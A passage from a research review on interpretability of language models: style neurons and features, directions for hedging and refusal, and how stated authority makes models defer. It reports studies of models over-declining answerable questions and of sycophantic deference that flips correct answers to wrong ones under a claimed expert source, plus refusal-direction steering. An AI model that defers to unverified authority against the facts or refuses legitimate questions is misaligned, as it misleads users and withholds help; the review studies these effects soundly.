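Steering heads worked better than steering whole layers, which agrees with Izawa and colleagues, although most of the gain came from the Chinese style. The advantage of adaptive strength is harder to explain. The sign of each $v_k$ is arbitrary in this kind of decomposition. Unless the code first flips the directions with negative $\beta_k$, the formula weakens the push for outputs that still need to move towards the target, instead of strengthening it.

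The two head studies measure different things, so one can find style in every layer while the other finds three heads in one layer. A probe can detect even a small difference between styles if it is consistent, whereas a head contribution score is high only if the difference is large. Because a probe's accuracy depends on distance relative to spread, a head whose outputs for two styles differ by only 0.01 can be easier to probe than one whose outputs differ by 1, even though the second head adds a hundred times as much to the difference between the styles. Small, consistent differences should also be common, because archaic words change the activations of every later token from the first layer onward.

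Many heads can therefore respond to style while few strongly affect it. Neither study tested this directly, since neither applied both measures to the same model. Ma and colleagues also don't report editing 64 randomly chosen heads, which would show whether high probing accuracy identifies heads that are useful for steering.

### Neurons that recognise Melville

A neuron here is one number in an MLP's expanded list. In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked for neurons that distinguish Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* from GPT-4's imitation of it. The analysis covered the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers of GPT-2 Medium, a small, older model with 24 layers. Of these neurons, 27,122 had significantly different average activations on the two texts (p < 0.05), compared with about 1,600 expected by chance.

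Most of the differences were still small. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two averages divided by the spread within each group. With 156 chunks of Melville and 153 of imitation, a $d$ of about 0.22 is statistically significant, but a classifier using only a neuron with that $d$ would be right just 54% of the time. According to the paper's tables, the average size of $d$ was 0.45, enough for 59% accuracy, and only 853 neurons exceeded 1.

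Even these figures are doubtful. The tables give a maximum $d$ of 3.12, while the text gives 1.4. The number of chunks is also too high, since a story of 14,000 words has roughly 18,000 tokens, which would make about 50 chunks of 512 tokens with an overlap of 128. If the real overlap was much larger, the same sentences were counted several times and the differences look more significant than they are. The paper also states that early layers barely distinguish the texts, but it reports measurements only for late layers, so it is no evidence that style is specific to them.

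Enkhbayar next set strongly discriminating neurons in layer 21 to zero and measured the style of the model's own writing with a score based on short words, sentence length and commas:

| Neurons removed | Change in style score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −13.4% |
| 2 | About 0 |
| 5 | −8.0% |
| 10 | +10.8% |
| 20 | +14.0% |
| 50 | +25.7% |

Removing 50 neurons raised the score from 0.793 to 0.997, and Enkhbayar suggests that neurons that respond to good prose may interfere with writing it. But removing neurons across layers 19 to 22 lowered the score by 20.7%. Amplifying literary neurons also produced more short words, longer sentences and more commas. A score that improves both when neurons are removed and when they are amplified may be mostly noise, especially if the removal tests used only three prompts, as the amplification tests did. Those prompts came from *Bartleby*, and the unmodified model's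 sample continuation closely follows Melville's, so the tests may partly measure how well the model has memorised the story.

In this experiment, ranking neurons by how well they distinguish two texts failed to predict the effect of removing them. This is unsurprising, because a neuron that is active after short words might make another short word more likely, less likely or neither. The experiment is too weak to show that removing these neurons improves prose.

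### Style features in sparse autoencoders

Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, some researchers use sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that they train to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few items from a very long list of features, as *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains. It converts an activation $h$ into feature strengths $z$ and then rebuilds the activation as $\hat h$:

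$$z=\sigma(hW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=zW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ usually sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

where the first term penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises using many features at once. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026), which looks for recurring writing habits in generated books, uses a list of 82,944 features and allows only 64 to be active at each token.

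Each feature's direction in the residual stream, $d_j$, is a row of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Researchers can steer with it by adding $\alpha d_j$ to the activation, as they would with a mean-difference vector. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) does this in a study of sycophancy.

Some features seem to control style. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that single features in two model architectures produce literary techniques on demand, including defamiliarisation, which makes familiar things seem strange. It found no such feature for free indirect discourse, in which a narrator slips into a character's thoughts without quoting them. The paper suggests that no single feature can produce some techniques because they depend more on structure than on vocabulary.

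In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), personality features were active at words related to the trait and at conjunctions, commas and full stops. Two of the neurons that Enkhbayar examined also responded to commas and conjunctions. A model may gather information about the preceding clause at punctuation, or the features may partly detect punctuation itself. Steering with the personality features changed the model's answers in most cases, which favours the first explanation, though a feature could do both.

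Features can also respond to a style without controlling it. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) warns that such a label can describe when the feature is active but not what it causes. Izawa and colleagues add that features often capture single words or their immediate context, and that retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features.

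These studies provide little evidence about which layer matters, because researchers typically choose a layer before training the autoencoder. *DeSRPA* (2026), a system for spoken role-play, trains its personality vectors at layer 15 and its vectors for a character's phrasing at layer 20, on the view that middle layers process meaning and deeper ones govern surface style. Izawa and colleagues' results don't fit that division well, since the same attention layer served humour, passion and evil in both of their main models.

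## Where hedging and refusal are represented

A model may be called cautious because it words an answer tentatively ("It may have been 1955"), because it is unsure and gives a different answer each time, or because it declines to answer. Any of these can occur without the others. A model can state a guess flatly, hedge a fact that it would repeat every time, or decline a question that it could have answered. A direction labelled "caution" could represent any of the three, so readers need to know how the researchers measured caution in the output to interpret a result about which layers encode it.

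### Measuring caution in the output

The simplest way to measure how unsure a text sounds is to count words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* subtracts the number of uncertainty markers, such as "perhaps", from the number of confidence markers, such as "clearly", and converts the result to a score per 100 words. A 50-word explanation with one "clearly" and three uses of "perhaps" scores −4. Word lists miss doubt expressed in other ways, such as naming two possible dates.

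A judge model can catch such cases. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define verbal uncertainty as

$$\mathrm{VU}(U\mid C)=1-\Pr(P\mid U,C)$$

where $\Pr(P\mid U,C)$ is the probability that a listener would give to the claim $P$ after hearing the answer $U$ to the question $C$. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct rate how decisive each answer sounded. The judge's instructions include examples about an episode of a television series. An answer that begins "I think" and names one episode has a verbal uncertainty of 0.2, an answer that offers two episodes has 0.5, and "I don't know" has 1. This scale therefore treats declining as the strongest form of hedging.

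To measure whether a model is actually unsure, researchers ask it the same question many times. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment* collects 15 verdicts on each moral dilemma and computes their normalised entropy,

$$-\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of verdicts in category $k$ and $K$ is the number of categories, in this case five. The score is 0 if all the verdicts agree and 1 if they are spread evenly. If 12 verdicts fall in one category and 3 in another, it is 0.31.

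Free-form answers need to be grouped by meaning before their entropy is computed, because "1955" and "It was in 1955" mean the same thing. Ji and colleagues use this measure, called semantic entropy. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B ten times when McDonald's sold a million burgers, the answers formed groups of 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1, with an entropy of 1.42. If all ten answers had different meanings, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30. The grouping is imperfect, since the group of three contains both 1954 and 1955.

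Semantic entropy can be low even when the model doesn't know the answer. Llama declined all ten times when asked which television creatures ate Blue String Pudding (the Clangers), so its semantic entropy was 0. Its entropy was also 0 on "What is a third divided by a half?", which it usually misread as 3 ÷ 0.5.

To measure how often a model declines, a judge only has to decide whether each reply counts as an answer. But a model that declines everything is useless, so *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) reports two rates. The abstention rate is how often the model declines when it should, and the over-abstention rate is how often it declines when the question is answerable.

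### A direction for verbal uncertainty

Ji and colleagues looked for verbal uncertainty in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used three sets of short factual questions: TriviaQA (written by trivia enthusiasts), NQ-Open (answerable from Wikipedia) and PopQA (generated from a database of facts about people, places and other entities). The models had to answer in one sentence and hedge if they were unsure. A judge scored the verbal uncertainty of several answers to each question, and the researchers kept the questions with the highest and lowest average scores.

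The direction at each layer was the mean difference between the two groups' activations at the last token of the question, scaled to length 1. The model hasn't written anything at this point, so the direction can't come from hedging words in the answer. But it can reflect other differences between the questions, such as how obscure their subjects are. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in Qwen3-1.7B, where a mean-difference vector for abstention also reflected the questions' topics and whether they concerned recent events.

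In all three models Ji and colleagues studied, the two groups of questions formed separate clusters from the middle layers onward. The directions from the three question sets also became similar there. They therefore chose roughly the upper half of each model, which was layers 15 to 31 for Llama and Mistral, which have 32 layers, and layers 16 to 27 for Qwen, which has 28.

Ji and colleagues then added a multiple of each layer's direction to the activations at every token. This made the answers sound less sure on all three question sets, while subtracting the directions made them sound surer, and larger multiples had larger effects. The effect was much smaller in Qwen than in the other two models, which they attribute to Qwen's larger activations. Directions from TriviaQA also worked on NQ-Open and PopQA.

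One concern is that the same judge chose the examples for the direction and scored the steered answers. As a check, Ji and colleagues built a second direction for Llama by using a separate embedding model to compare answers with stock phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure". This second direction had the same kind of effect on TriviaQA.

These experiments don't identify which layers matter, because the researchers steered all the layers in the range at once. Information about how unsure the answer will sound may also be available in earlier layers. When Ji and colleagues trained probes to predict verbal uncertainty, they selected layers 5 to 20 for TriviaQA and PopQA, and 10 to 20 for NQ-Open, based on performance.

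It is also unclear whether the direction represents hedging or declining. In one example, the question was which river bounds Manhattan besides the Hudson and the East River. Without steering, the model answered the Harlem River. At steering strengths of 0.14 and 0.70, it said it was unsure but still gave the same answer. At 1.4, it declined to answer.

The judge's scale may explain this progression. In the judge's examples, answers that hedge but still offer an episode score only 0.2 to 0.5 for verbal uncertainty. For their work on hallucination, Ji and colleagues built the direction from questions that scored at least 0.9, so the model probably declined most of them. The direction may therefore represent saying "I don't know" more than hedging an answer.

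### Sounding surer than the model is

Ji and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is wrong and the model didn't decline. They suspected that many hallucinations occur when a model is unsure but doesn't sound it. To test this, they trained logistic regression to predict hallucinations from semantic entropy, verbal uncertainty or both. The table gives the AUC for each, in that order:

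| Question set | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.79 / 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.72 / 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.73 / 0.75 |
| NQ-Open | 0.65 / 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.65 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.62 / 0.62 |
| PopQA | 0.71 / 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.53 / 0.76 / 0.75 |

Using both measures was better than using semantic entropy alone in all nine cases, though the gain ranged from 0.005 for Llama on TriviaQA to 0.22 for Qwen on PopQA.

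Some of this gain probably comes from predicting refusals. A declined answer can't count as a hallucination, and high verbal uncertainty is a sign that the model will decline. All three models declined most often on PopQA, where verbal uncertainty also helped most.

Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also used probes at the end of the question to predict both kinds of uncertainty. With these predictions, the AUC for Llama was 0.74 on TriviaQA, 0.57 on NQ-Open and 0.75 on PopQA. On TriviaQA and PopQA, a developer could therefore get a useful warning before the model starts its answer.

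To reduce hallucinations, Ji and colleagues steered only the answers that their detector flagged. With semantic entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the strength for question $x$ was

$$\alpha(x)=\min\big(\max(\mathrm{SU}(x)-\mathrm{VU}(x),\,0),\,\alpha_{\max}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{SU}$ is the rescaled entropy and $\alpha_{\max}$ is a limit set for each model. If $\mathrm{SU}$ is 0.8 and $\mathrm{VU}$ is 0.3, the strength is 0.5 (provided the limit is at least that high). If the answer already sounds as unsure as the model is, the strength is 0. Averaged over the three question sets, the percentages of answers before and after steering were:

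| Model | Confidently wrong | Wrong, confident or hedged | Declined | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 32.4 → 25.7 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 46.9 → 35.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 48.1 → 43.1 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 29.7 → 27.0 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Confidently wrong answers fell by 21% to 38%, and correct answers fell slightly. The models often refused to answer, although Ji and colleagues present the method as a way to get nuanced hedging instead of refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, confidently wrong answers fell by 10.1 percentage points, all wrong answers fell by 6.7 points, and refusals rose by 8.8 points. About two thirds of the net improvement therefore came from giving fewer wrong answers rather than hedging them. The proportion was about the same in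 Mistral, but in Qwen most of the improvement came from hedging.

Random vectors of similar strength also helped. For Llama-3.1-8B, the percentages of confidently wrong answers were:

| Question set | No steering | Random vector | Verbal uncertainty direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| NQ-Open | 40.2 | 35.2 | 26.2 |
| PopQA | 33.7 | 28.8 | 21.6 |

The direction has a clear effect of its own on NQ-Open and PopQA, but on TriviaQA a random disturbance produced about three quarters of the improvement.

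### Training a model to express uncertainty

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) changed Llama through training instead of steering. They trained one version to state its confidence as a number after its answer, and another to write an uncertainty marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. They then compared each version's layers with the original model's.

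For the stated number $p$, between 0 and 1, the reward was $2p-p^2$ if the answer was correct and $-p^2$ if it was wrong. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being correct, the expected reward is

$$q(2p-p^2)-(1-q)p^2=2pq-p^2$$

This is highest when $p=q$, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. The penalty for a wrong answer is 0.81 at a stated confidence of 0.9, but only 0.04 at 0.2.

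Training reduced the average stated confidence from 0.87 to 0.40, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy among answers given with similar confidence, fell from 0.383 to 0.049.

At the token where the model states its confidence, CKA between the original and trained models stayed close to 1 at every layer. Guo and colleagues also used the logit lens to convert the activations into probabilities for each confidence number. In the original model, most of the probability ended up on high numbers whether the answer was correct or wrong. After training, the late layers shifted probability towards low numbers for many wrong answers. The researchers conclude that the model already had a weak signal of its own reliability and that training mainly sharpened the late step that turns this signal into a number.

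The evidence is consistent with that account but doesn't establish it. The average confidence fell by more than half, which could have resulted from a shift shared by all the examples, and CKA would miss such a shift. The logit lens also favours late layers. A patching test suggests that the signal is spread over many tokens. Replacing the activation where the model states its confidence had very little effect, while replacing activations at random points in the reasoning had a larger one.

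A correct answer earned a reward of 5 without the uncertainty marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Over six datasets, the share of wrong answers that contained the marker rose from about 46% to 82%. The paper gives 38% and 59%, but those appear to be shares of all answers. By the same calculation, the share of correct answers that contained the marker rose from 3% to about 36%.

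This training changed the activations more, with CKA at the marker falling progressively in the later layers. The marker comes earlier in the reply than a final confidence score, but that doesn't mean the change is in earlier layers.

The abstract also describes the changes to the model's parameters as concentrated in late layers. But according to the appendix, both kinds of training changed the weights by similar amounts and in similar places, so the contrast is in the activations. Probes on the activations around the first marker predicted wrong answers with an AUC of 0.74 at both layer 16 and the final layer.

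### Detecting unanswerable questions without declining them

A model may internally represent a question as unanswerable and still answer it. A small, informal experiment from 2026 found signs of this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its results are preliminary. It used 3,369 questions, about 1,000 of which had no knowable answer because they were, for example, subjective or about the future. A probe at layer 15, applied to the last prompt token, distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

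The probe may have relied on wording, since questions about the future often contain "will", and the experiment had no word-count baseline. The model also declined about 27% of the answerable questions and a slightly smaller share of the unanswerable ones. It may not have known the answers to some of the answerable questions it declined. A small judge model labelled which responses declined, and the experimenter checked only 15 examples by hand. The experiment covered one model, and without steering it can't show whether Llama uses the information the probe found.

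### One refusal direction or several

As Itai and colleagues recount, Arditi and colleagues (2024) subtracted average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones and found that one direction mediates much of a model's refusal behaviour. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse even harmless requests. Later researchers have asked whether the same direction also mediates refusals made for other reasons.

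Itai and colleagues studied three reasons for hedging or refusing: an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and a conflict with human values. Earlier work had taken harmful and harmless requests from separate collections, which can differ in much more than harm. Itai and colleagues instead used pairs of prompts that differ in one slot. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, but adding "2006" makes it clear. For missing knowledge, they replaced a real novel with an invented one. They computed each direction from 64 pairs, using activations at the last token of the prompt.

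They then steered Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, one layer at a time. Adding any of the three directions made the model decline answerable questions more often, and the effects were concentrated in the middle layers. Directions from unmatched collections had a weaker effect, and random vectors had none. Each direction also affected abstention for the other two reasons, which suggests that the three share a component.

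The middle layers may differ from the others somewhat less than they appear to. The main results use the same steering strength at every layer, which probably makes the steering relatively weaker in the later layers. Steering the early layers often made the text collapse, and the researchers left those layers out of the analysis.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, measured the overlap more closely. They wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: one the model should decline for lack of knowledge, one it should decline for safety, and an answerable version of each. They tested Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and versions they had trained further to decline for either reason.

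At the last prompt token, the cosine similarity between the knowledge and safety directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, between a quarter and half of the way up each model, and stayed high in later layers. Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.95 with the direction midway between the two, but this follows from the first result ($\sqrt{(1+0.79)/2}\approx0.95$) and isn't additional evidence.

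Probes trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, while those trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58% to 63% on safety refusals. Son and colleagues infer that the safety direction contains more of the shared signal. However, accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold, so a useful direction can score poorly if the threshold is in the wrong place.

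In the upper layers, knowledge refusals became more closely aligned with representations of uncertainty, and safety refusals with representations of policy. Son and colleagues therefore propose that a model first commits to refusing and later specifies the reason. But they kept only prompts that all six models declined or answered as intended, so a signal that something is wrong with a request always occurred together with a refusal. Comparing activations can't separate the two, so the shared early component could be either one.

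*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions and sparse-autoencoder features across several categories of non-compliance, and argues that a single direction is not enough to describe refusal. This can be reconciled with the 2024 result, because one direction can have a broad effect on refusal even if several distinct directions exist. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.75 are 41° apart, but pushing an activation along one also moves it 75% as far along the other.

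### Do hedging and refusal share a direction?

None of these studies establishes whether hedging and refusal share a direction. Ji and colleagues steered verbal uncertainty from the middle layers upward, and Itai and colleagues affected abstention most in the middle layers, so the layers overlap. But these experiments used different models, and directions in the same layers can be unrelated.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that, in Qwen3-1.7B, a probe direction for abstaining due to lack of knowledge mostly raised the probability of words that open a hedged refusal. The paper interprets this as a late-layer commitment to a particular opening, not a general representation of what the model knows, and describes the direction as distinct from the one for safety refusals. Hedging may therefore be closer to abstaining due to lack of knowledge than to refusing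 for safety reasons.

Testing this would require answers that hedge but still commit to a claim. Son et al. and Itai et al. compared only reasons for declining, while Ji et al. put hedged and declined answers on one scale. A researcher could sort a model's answers to similar questions into plain, hedged and declined, then compute two directions at each layer, one from plain to hedged and one from hedged to declined.

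If hedging is a mild form of refusal, the hedging and refusal directions should be similar, and steering a model strongly along the hedging direction should make it refuse. If the two directions are nearly at right angles, a developer may be able to get more hedged answers, such as "probably 1955", without also getting more refusals, such as "I am unable to verify that".

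## How stated authority is represented and used

Deference depends on who the prompt names as holding a view, whereas hedging and refusal depend mostly on what the question asks. Researchers can therefore study deference by keeping a claim fixed and changing only its source. Several studies from 2026 do this, and all find that a credible source can make a model abandon a correct answer. They find the effect at different layers, from near the bottom of one model to four fifths of the way up another.

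### How far models defer

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with two possible answers and asked for a one-sentence reply. In one condition, a note before the question began "According to the verified source, the answer is" and named the wrong option. Seven of the models switched to the wrong option on between 45% and 88% of the questions they had answered correctly without the note. The eighth, Gemini-3.1-Pro, switched on only 0.6%.

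The researchers also replaced the note with a claim from the user, "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure", followed by the same wrong answer. In several models this had much less effect:

| Model | Rise in wrong answers, verified source (points) | Rise in wrong answers, expert user (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 79.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.3 | 20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 78.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.5 | −3.1 |
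| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

The gap was smaller in OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3.5-27B, where the user's claim had about 75% and 85% of the source's effect, respectively. OLMo-2-32B responded similarly to the user's claim and the source.

A model can flip from a correct answer that was only a guess. OLMo-3.1 got 53% of the questions wrong without a note, which is no better than guessing between two options. Many of its correct answers must have been lucky, and accepting a verified source is reasonable when the alternative is a guess. The flips are more worrying in Gemma-4 and Grok-4.20, which got only about 10% wrong without the note.

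In the five open models, a note that the wrong answer was suggested by one source flipped fewer answers than the verified-source note did. Kumar and Chopra conclude that compliance rises with the authority of the wording. But in their list of prompts, the weaker notes also named the correct answer ("the answer might be X, not Y") and the verified-source note did not, which may explain some of the difference.

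The source's rank matters too. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 open models on questions about mathematics, law and medicine, each followed by a hint from a person at one of four levels of expertise. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of a set of medical exam questions correctly without hints. With hints, its accuracy changed as follows:

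| Source of the hint | Hint is correct (points) | Hint is wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

The paper's text describes the first-year student's correct hints as having almost no effect, but the table shows that they lowered the model's score by nearly 13 points. The model seems to treat a beginner's support as evidence against an answer. Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, losing 8.3 points when the student was right and gaining 2.4 when the student was wrong. These models are therefore not just copying the last letter mentioned in the prompt.

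Credentials that users claim for themselves may matter less. Wang and colleagues varied the user's stated skill from beginner to advanced, and sycophancy rates changed by at most 4.4 percentage points (reported in Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026, *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*). Joswin and colleagues attribute the small change to vague descriptions of skill, which were often paired with questions from an unrelated field.

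### Separate directions for sources and users

Kumar and Chopra tested whether deference to a source and agreement with a user are the same thing inside a model, in which case one direction should control both. They computed two mean-difference vectors, using prompts with no note as the baseline for each. The source direction came from prompts with the wrong verified-source note, and the user direction came from prompts with the user's claim. They then projected out each direction on both kinds of prompt, with a version of Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis as a control. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each model followed the wrong answer.

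| Model and layer | Direction removed | Prompts with a source | Prompts with a user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, layer 5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| | Assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, layer 16 | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| | Assistant | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, layer 22 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |
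| | Assistant | −0.7 | +2.7 |
| OLMo-2-32B, layer 22 | Source | −65.9 | −46.5 |
| | User | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| | Assistant | −70.1 | −6.5 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, each direction mostly affects its own kind of prompt. The separation is one-sided in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did. In OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction reduced deference to sources as much as removing the source direction did, so Kumar and Chopra exclude this model from their causal claim.

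The two directions are also almost parallel, which makes the result hard to explain. Suppose that the source note shifts an activation by a vector of length 1, and that this shift has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the user direction. After removal of the user direction, the part of the shift that remains has length

$$\sqrt{1-c^2}$$

In Qwen3.5, the cosine $c$ between the user and source directions is 0.914, so removing the user direction leaves about 0.41 of the source's average shift, and this remainder plausibly carries much of the effect. In GPT-OSS, $c$ is 0.995. Removing the user direction leaves only a tenth of the shift, yet it reduces deference to sources by only 9.4 points, compared with 77.5 for removing the source direction. For the remaining tenth to carry the effect, the model would have to be extremely sensitive to the difference between two directions less than 6° apart.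 Kumar and Chopra suggest that the large shared part encodes that someone has endorsed an answer and the small remainder encodes who did, but they haven't isolated either part.

Besides the speaker, the prompts differ in wording and position. The source's note comes before the question, and the user's claim comes after it.

### Changing the speaker without changing the words

A second experiment deals with some of these problems. Kumar and Chopra wrote pairs of prompts that quote the same claim in the same place and differ only in whether they introduce the speaker as "a verified expert source" or "the user". They averaged the activations over the tokens of this cue and subtracted the average for neutral prompts, which gives a source shift $s$ and a user shift $u$. They then took the difference between the shifts and removed whatever lies along their average:

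$$m=\frac{s+u}{2},\qquad d=(s-u)-\frac{(s-u)\cdot m}{\lVert m\rVert^2}\,m$$

If $s$ is (4, 1) and $u$ is (3, −1), their average $m$ is (3.5, 0) and their difference is (1, 2). Removing the part of the difference that lies along $m$ leaves (0, 2). The 1 is removed because it only reflects that the source's endorsement registers more strongly than the user's in the direction they share.

The researchers fixed the layer and strength on 800 prompts, then tested on 512 new ones. They subtracted the vector at every cue token of source prompts and added it at every cue token of user prompts:

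| Model and layer | Original gap between source and user (points) | Source prompts pushed towards user | User prompts pushed towards source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, layer 5 | 20.1 | −11.0 | +11.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, layer 16 | 50.0 | −30.5 | +32.0 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, layer 22 | 34.0 | −19.4 | +20.3 |

Each push closed more than half the gap. The result held under three wordings of the cue and with the cue before or after the question. In Qwen3.5, patches at random tokens had almost no effect. This is better evidence than the removal test provided that the models treat the two kinds of speaker differently. It doesn't prove that the vector represents identity alone, since "verified expert" conveys a credential as well as describing a speaker, as the paper acknowledges.

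The distinction matters to developers who want to use steering to reduce sycophancy. Kumar and Chopra tuned a standard sycophancy vector for each of these three models, and it lowered deference to wrong sources by only 3 to 17 points.

### One authority direction, and a model it does not control

Kumar and Chopra also computed a general authority direction by averaging the shifts caused by correct and incorrect source notes. They took out any overlap with the assistant direction, then removed the authority direction from prompts in which the source was wrong. The share of wrong answers fell from 42.7% to 5.2% in Qwen3.5, from 82.8% to 53.3% in OLMo-2, from 83.4% to 64.0% in OLMo-3.1 and from 59.9% to 44.0% in GPT-OSS.

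Some of these recoveries are doubtful. In one example, OLMo-3.1's reply still gave Barack Obama's birth year as 1959, then appended a tag with the right answer, 1961. The scoring script counted the reply as correct. The researchers also didn't check whether the models could still benefit from a correct source, so the edit may have made them ignore sources altogether.

Adding the direction to prompts with no note made the models switch to the wrong option on 16% (Qwen3.5, layer 2) to 59% (OLMo-3.1, layer 15) of the questions they had answered correctly. The paper presents this as evidence that the direction causes deference, but the edit may instead weaken the models' preference for their original answers. A prompt without a note contains no claim to defer to, and a direction averaged over right and wrong endorsements shouldn't favour either option. OLMo-3.1 was already close to guessing,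 and a model that guessed again would switch about half the time. Random vectors changed the results by no more than 2 points, however, so an arbitrary disturbance doesn't explain the effect.

None of this worked in Gemma-4. The source note flipped 63% of its correct answers, but removing the authority direction lowered deference by only 3 points. Adding the direction flipped 10.6% of answers in one run and 1.7% in a repeat with the same setting. The researchers suspect that the direction encodes whether an endorsement is present and how strong it is, but doesn't control how the model responds to it. Gemma-4's activations were indeed ordered along the direction by the strength of the note. But a probe at the chosen token barely distinguished prompts with a note from prompts without one (AUC 0.53 to 0.60), so the researchers may also have been looking at the wrong token.

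### Exchanging authority between prompts

Steering shows the effect of pushing activations along a direction, but not whether the model relies on that direction without intervention. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) designed a test for this reliance in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*

The researchers' prompts contain a false statement followed by a question, such as what colour the grass is. The statement has either high authority ("The grass is definitely purple") or low authority ("There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple"). The researchers compared the model's scores for twelve colours. In one set of steering tests, Qwen2.5-7B followed the false statement in 90% of high-authority prompts and 14% of low-authority ones.

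To find an authority direction, they used different prompts, in which the statement was true. At each layer, they computed the mean difference in activations between the high- and low-authority wordings at the final prompt token and scaled it to a unit vector $s$. Because the statement and the model's knowledge agree in these prompts, the direction can't come from a conflict between them.

The paper calls an activation's position along this direction, $z=s\cdot h$, its authority coordinate. For each pair of prompts with a false statement, the researchers gave the low-authority prompt the coordinate of its high-authority partner:

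$$h'_L = h_L + (z_H - z_L)\,s$$

They also made the opposite exchange. Everything at right angles to $s$ stayed as it was.

Suppose the coordinate is 2 for the rumour and 7 for the definite statement. The exchange adds exactly 5, which brings the coordinate to 7, a value the model itself produced on an almost identical prompt. Steering can add any amount the researcher chooses. Shih and colleagues also tried steering, and raised the rate of following the rumours from 14% to 76% by adding four times the average difference at layer 21. In our example, that would move the coordinate from 2 to 22, perhaps far outside anything the model reaches on ordinary text. Success at 22 would show that the direction can change the answer, but only success at 7 would suggest that the difference between 2 and 7 is part of why the model follows the definite statement more often.

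Exchanging the coordinate at a single layer had a small effect. As in Xu's persona tests, the original words are still in the prompt, so later attention heads can read them again and move the coordinate back. Shih and colleagues therefore repeated the exchange at eight layers, every second one from 10 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and from 12 to 26 in OLMo-2-7B. Each time, they took the replacement value from an unedited run. Repeating the exchange stops later layers from undoing the edit, but the result then applies to the eight layers together and can't be attributed to any one of them.

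To measure the effect, they compared how often the model followed the false statement before and after the exchange:

$$\text{gap closure}=\frac{(p_{L\leftarrow H}-p_L)+(p_H-p_{H\leftarrow L})}{p_H-p_L}$$

Here $p_H$ and $p_L$ are the original rates, and $p_{L\leftarrow H}$ is the rate for low-authority prompts that received high-authority coordinates. Gap closure was 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. Random directions closed almost none of the gap.

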